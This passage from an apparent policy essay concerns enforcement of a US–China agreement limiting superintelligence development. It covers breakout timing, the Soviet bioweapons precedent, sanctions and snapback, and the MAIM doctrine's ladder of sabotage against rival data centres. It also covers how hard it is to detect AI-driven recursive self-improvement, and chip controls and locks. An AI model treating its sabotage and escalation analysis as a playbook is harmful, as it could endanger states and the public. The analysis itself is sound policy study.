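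Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that full automation could speed up AI development tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. Suppose both countries have stopped at the same level and one secretly restarts at that speed. If the other takes two months to notice and one month to respond, the cheater gains 30 months of ordinary progress. Without the speed-up it would gain only three months, about the present gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

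Fear of retaliation would also be weaker than it is with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worth making only if the prize for winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the loss from making the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 when it has a 10% chance. Missiles that can survive an attack lower the chance of success, which makes waiting safe.

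In the paper's model of AI, whoever gets the decisive system first dominates completely, and the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting gives a country no protection, so a government that suspects cheating has a strong reason to cheat as well.

That conclusion depends on the lead being decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think nuclear powers could probably protect enough weapons to retaliate even against a rival with superintelligence, and that the country that is behind might steal the leader's model. If they are right, a cheater would gain less and its rival could spend longer checking the evidence. But governments will act on what they fear, and neither side can safely test whether a lead would be decisive.

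Negotiators can either shorten the time others need to respond or lengthen the time a cheater needs. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took the second approach, removing enough centrifuges and enriched uranium that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. Under an AI agreement, the parties could similarly disconnect or dismantle large groups of chips, so that a cheater would have to rebuild them where inspectors might notice.

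Fast responses are also dangerous, because inspectors will sometimes be wrong. If they make 1,000 checks a year and 1% give a false alarm, they will report ten violations a year that never happened. If real cheating occurs once a decade, there will be 100 false alarms for each real case. The first response therefore has to be one that a wrongly accused government can accept, such as an immediate visit or a temporary shutdown of one site.

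### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon afterwards. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days of wartime production.

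Scientists worked on smallpox, plague and other diseases, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Real medical research gave them a plausible reason to have their equipment, and the convention had no inspectors to check. Alibek said he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were secretly running a programme as well, although President Nixon had ended theirs in 1969.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but it could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible.

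The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme's scale. By then the violation had gone on for some 15 years. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

The Soviet Union faced very few consequences. Britain and the United States complained to Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990 but did not take the case to the Security Council or impose sanctions, largely because they wanted his help with German reunification and arms reductions. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts obstructed them and denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed to further visits that September, but these tapered off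 and ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered the military's own biological laboratories.

Whistleblowers were important here, as Scher expects them to be for secret AI research, but a superintelligence agreement, in which months matter, would need them to come forward far sooner. The case also shows that proof of cheating doesn't guarantee a response. The American and British governments had other business with Gorbachev, just as a future American president might overlook a suspicious Chinese data centre to protect a trade deal.

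### Ways to answer a violation

A government that catches a rival cheating has several choices.

| Response | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Halting some of its own duties, such as sharing data | It also loses information about the cheater |
| Sanctions | Cutting off trade, finance or chips | They work slowly and hurt both economies |
| Withdrawal | Ending all of its own duties | The race restarts |
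| Sabotage | Secretly damaging the cheater's project | It may cause only a delay |
| Attack | Destroying data centres or power plants | It could start a nuclear war |

Egel and Vaynman argue that a violation need not end an agreement. The Soviet Union broke the second SALT treaty by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a radar station at Krasnoyarsk. Neither treaty collapsed as a result. Since 1972, treaties between Washington and Moscow have included joint commissions where officials can sort out suspected violations before their leaders have to take a public position.

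The 2015 agreement with Iran was designed so that a veto in the Security Council could not block penalties. After a complaint, earlier sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would guarantee their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty still depended on governments being willing to enforce it.

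An AI agreement could use the same idea without the United Nations. American licences for chips or rented computing could expire every three months unless Washington confirmed that inspections were going well. China could do the same with its exports of rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. Either side could then respond to a violation by letting a permit lapse. But each could also invent a violation to win a trade dispute.

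### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They propose relying on sabotage to stop anyone from racing to superintelligence, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

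According to this argument, a country that built superintelligence alone might dominate its rivals completely, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore regard the project as a threat to their survival whether or not it worked. They could stop it, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are vulnerable to spies, hackers and missiles. A government that understood this would expect rivals to stop its project, so it would not start one.

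Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies collect information about a rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its power or cooling.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They believe this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, but that governments should make it safer. They want each side to explain what would provoke it, build data centres far from cities and agree not to protect them so well that nobody could stop them. The last measure resembles the 1972 limit on missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. Inspections would let governments spare data centres that only run ordinary services. They intend the standoff to last until better checks are available.

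The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. In the paper's example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person.

Evidence from 2026 suggests this line would be hard to see. Even with access to Anthropic's private records, METR could estimate only roughly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign spy service would have to judge from outside whether people were still directing enough of the research. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami, because a developer can automate its research in steps too small to justify an attack.

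MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs something like inspections before it can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In strategy exercises, players who sabotaged each other's AI projects slowed progress but did not stop it.

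If hidden sabotage only causes delays, a frightened government may move up the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to block hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even the third step could be extremely dangerous. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", a phrase he quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* from an essay he wrote with two colleagues.

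Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that most forecasts give recursive AI self-improvement months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to intervene. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what kind of cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. If talking fails, they argue, a mild act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

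The comparison with the power grid is flawed because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a government might miss a recursion or attack one that did not exist. Mild sabotage also sends a clear message only if the victim recognises it as a message, and engineers whose training run fails may blame a faulty chip.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive when they say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare cyberattacks whatever the policy is called. But leaving data centres vulnerable is a choice, and it would also help criminals and thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be secure against terrorists but not against a superpower, which would be hard to achieve. Amodei, by contrast, gave better security for Anthropic's weights as a reason for delaying its next model.

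In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to work if the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American work by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, but they show that a series of steps can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

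The leaders' behaviour in 2026 fits a low estimate. Trump and Xi have discussed AI at several summits, and neither has publicly described the other's training runs as grounds for an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless. It adds that this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

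Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make their data centres harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. His plan is safer than MAIM if he is right. But if automated research suddenly speeds up, well-protected data centres would make it harder to stop a country that had broken its promise.

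MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. This would sacrifice more of AI's benefits, but outsiders can see a new data centre much more easily than a change in how researchers work. An inspection agreement would add another visible line, because if a government expelled the inspectors, its rival would know that something had changed.

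### When a party leaves

Governments can also abandon an agreement openly. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the Iran agreement in 2018, although the other side was complying in both cases. Chinese negotiators may therefore worry less about secret American cheating than about the next president withdrawing.

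New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows how an agreement can break down gradually. It took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States then withheld most of its own.

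In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not turn it into an agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections had stopped almost six years before the warhead limits ended. That was tolerable because satellites could still count missile silos and neither country could build hundreds of missiles unnoticed. If inspectors had to leave data centres, outsiders would quickly lose track of what the chips were doing.

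The rules for leaving also matter. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Under an AI agreement, three months' notice could be too short if the departing country already had the chips and was ready to train. Negotiators could require a year's notice and keep inspectors in place during that time. They could also put locks on chips supplied under the agreement, so that the chips stopped working if the country that owned them left. A determined government might break the locks or throw out the inspectors, but either act would warn the other members.

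### States and developers that never join

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave other countries free to continue. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. A company that disliked the limits might also move to a country outside the agreement, taking its researchers and perhaps its model weights.

One answer is to deny outsiders advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to enriched uranium, and want sellers to record every buyer and resale. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there and that old ones had been destroyed. Chips could also be designed to need regular permission from their supplier to keep working, or to connect only to other chips on an approved list. They say that none of these measures would be perfectly secure.

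Denying other countries a product works best while few can make it, but it encourages those shut out to make their own, as China is trying to do with chips. If China joined an agreement, it would have to stop selling to outsiders too, and the United States would be asking China to help enforce controls it had used against China itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such cooperation when they worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies.

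Better methods also make denying a country chips less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a country limited to a hundredth of the chips it wants could catch up with today's models in a little over four years.

The other answer is to offer outsiders enough that they prefer to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear energy. But such help can also spread the ability to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test led supplier countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports.

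AI offers a safer kind of benefit, because a country can use a model over the internet without holding its weights. Members could provide cheap access for hospitals, schools and scientists, and withdraw it if a government broke the rules, whereas a country that had received chips or weights would still have them. But governments may not want to depend on a service that Washington or Beijing can switch off, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Having several suppliers in different countries, with a promise not to cut off members that comply, would make the offer more attractive.

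The better approach to those outside an agreement depends on who they are. A criminal group has no reason to accept the rules, so denying it access is the only choice, and that fails once a dangerous model's weights are public. A country that wants AI for its economy has good reason to take the benefits. Russia is a harder case because it has nuclear weapons and a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' work or stealing their models. Russia might welcome an agreement that stopped everyone from building superintelligence, but a joint American and Chinese project to build it would give Russia two rivals to fear.
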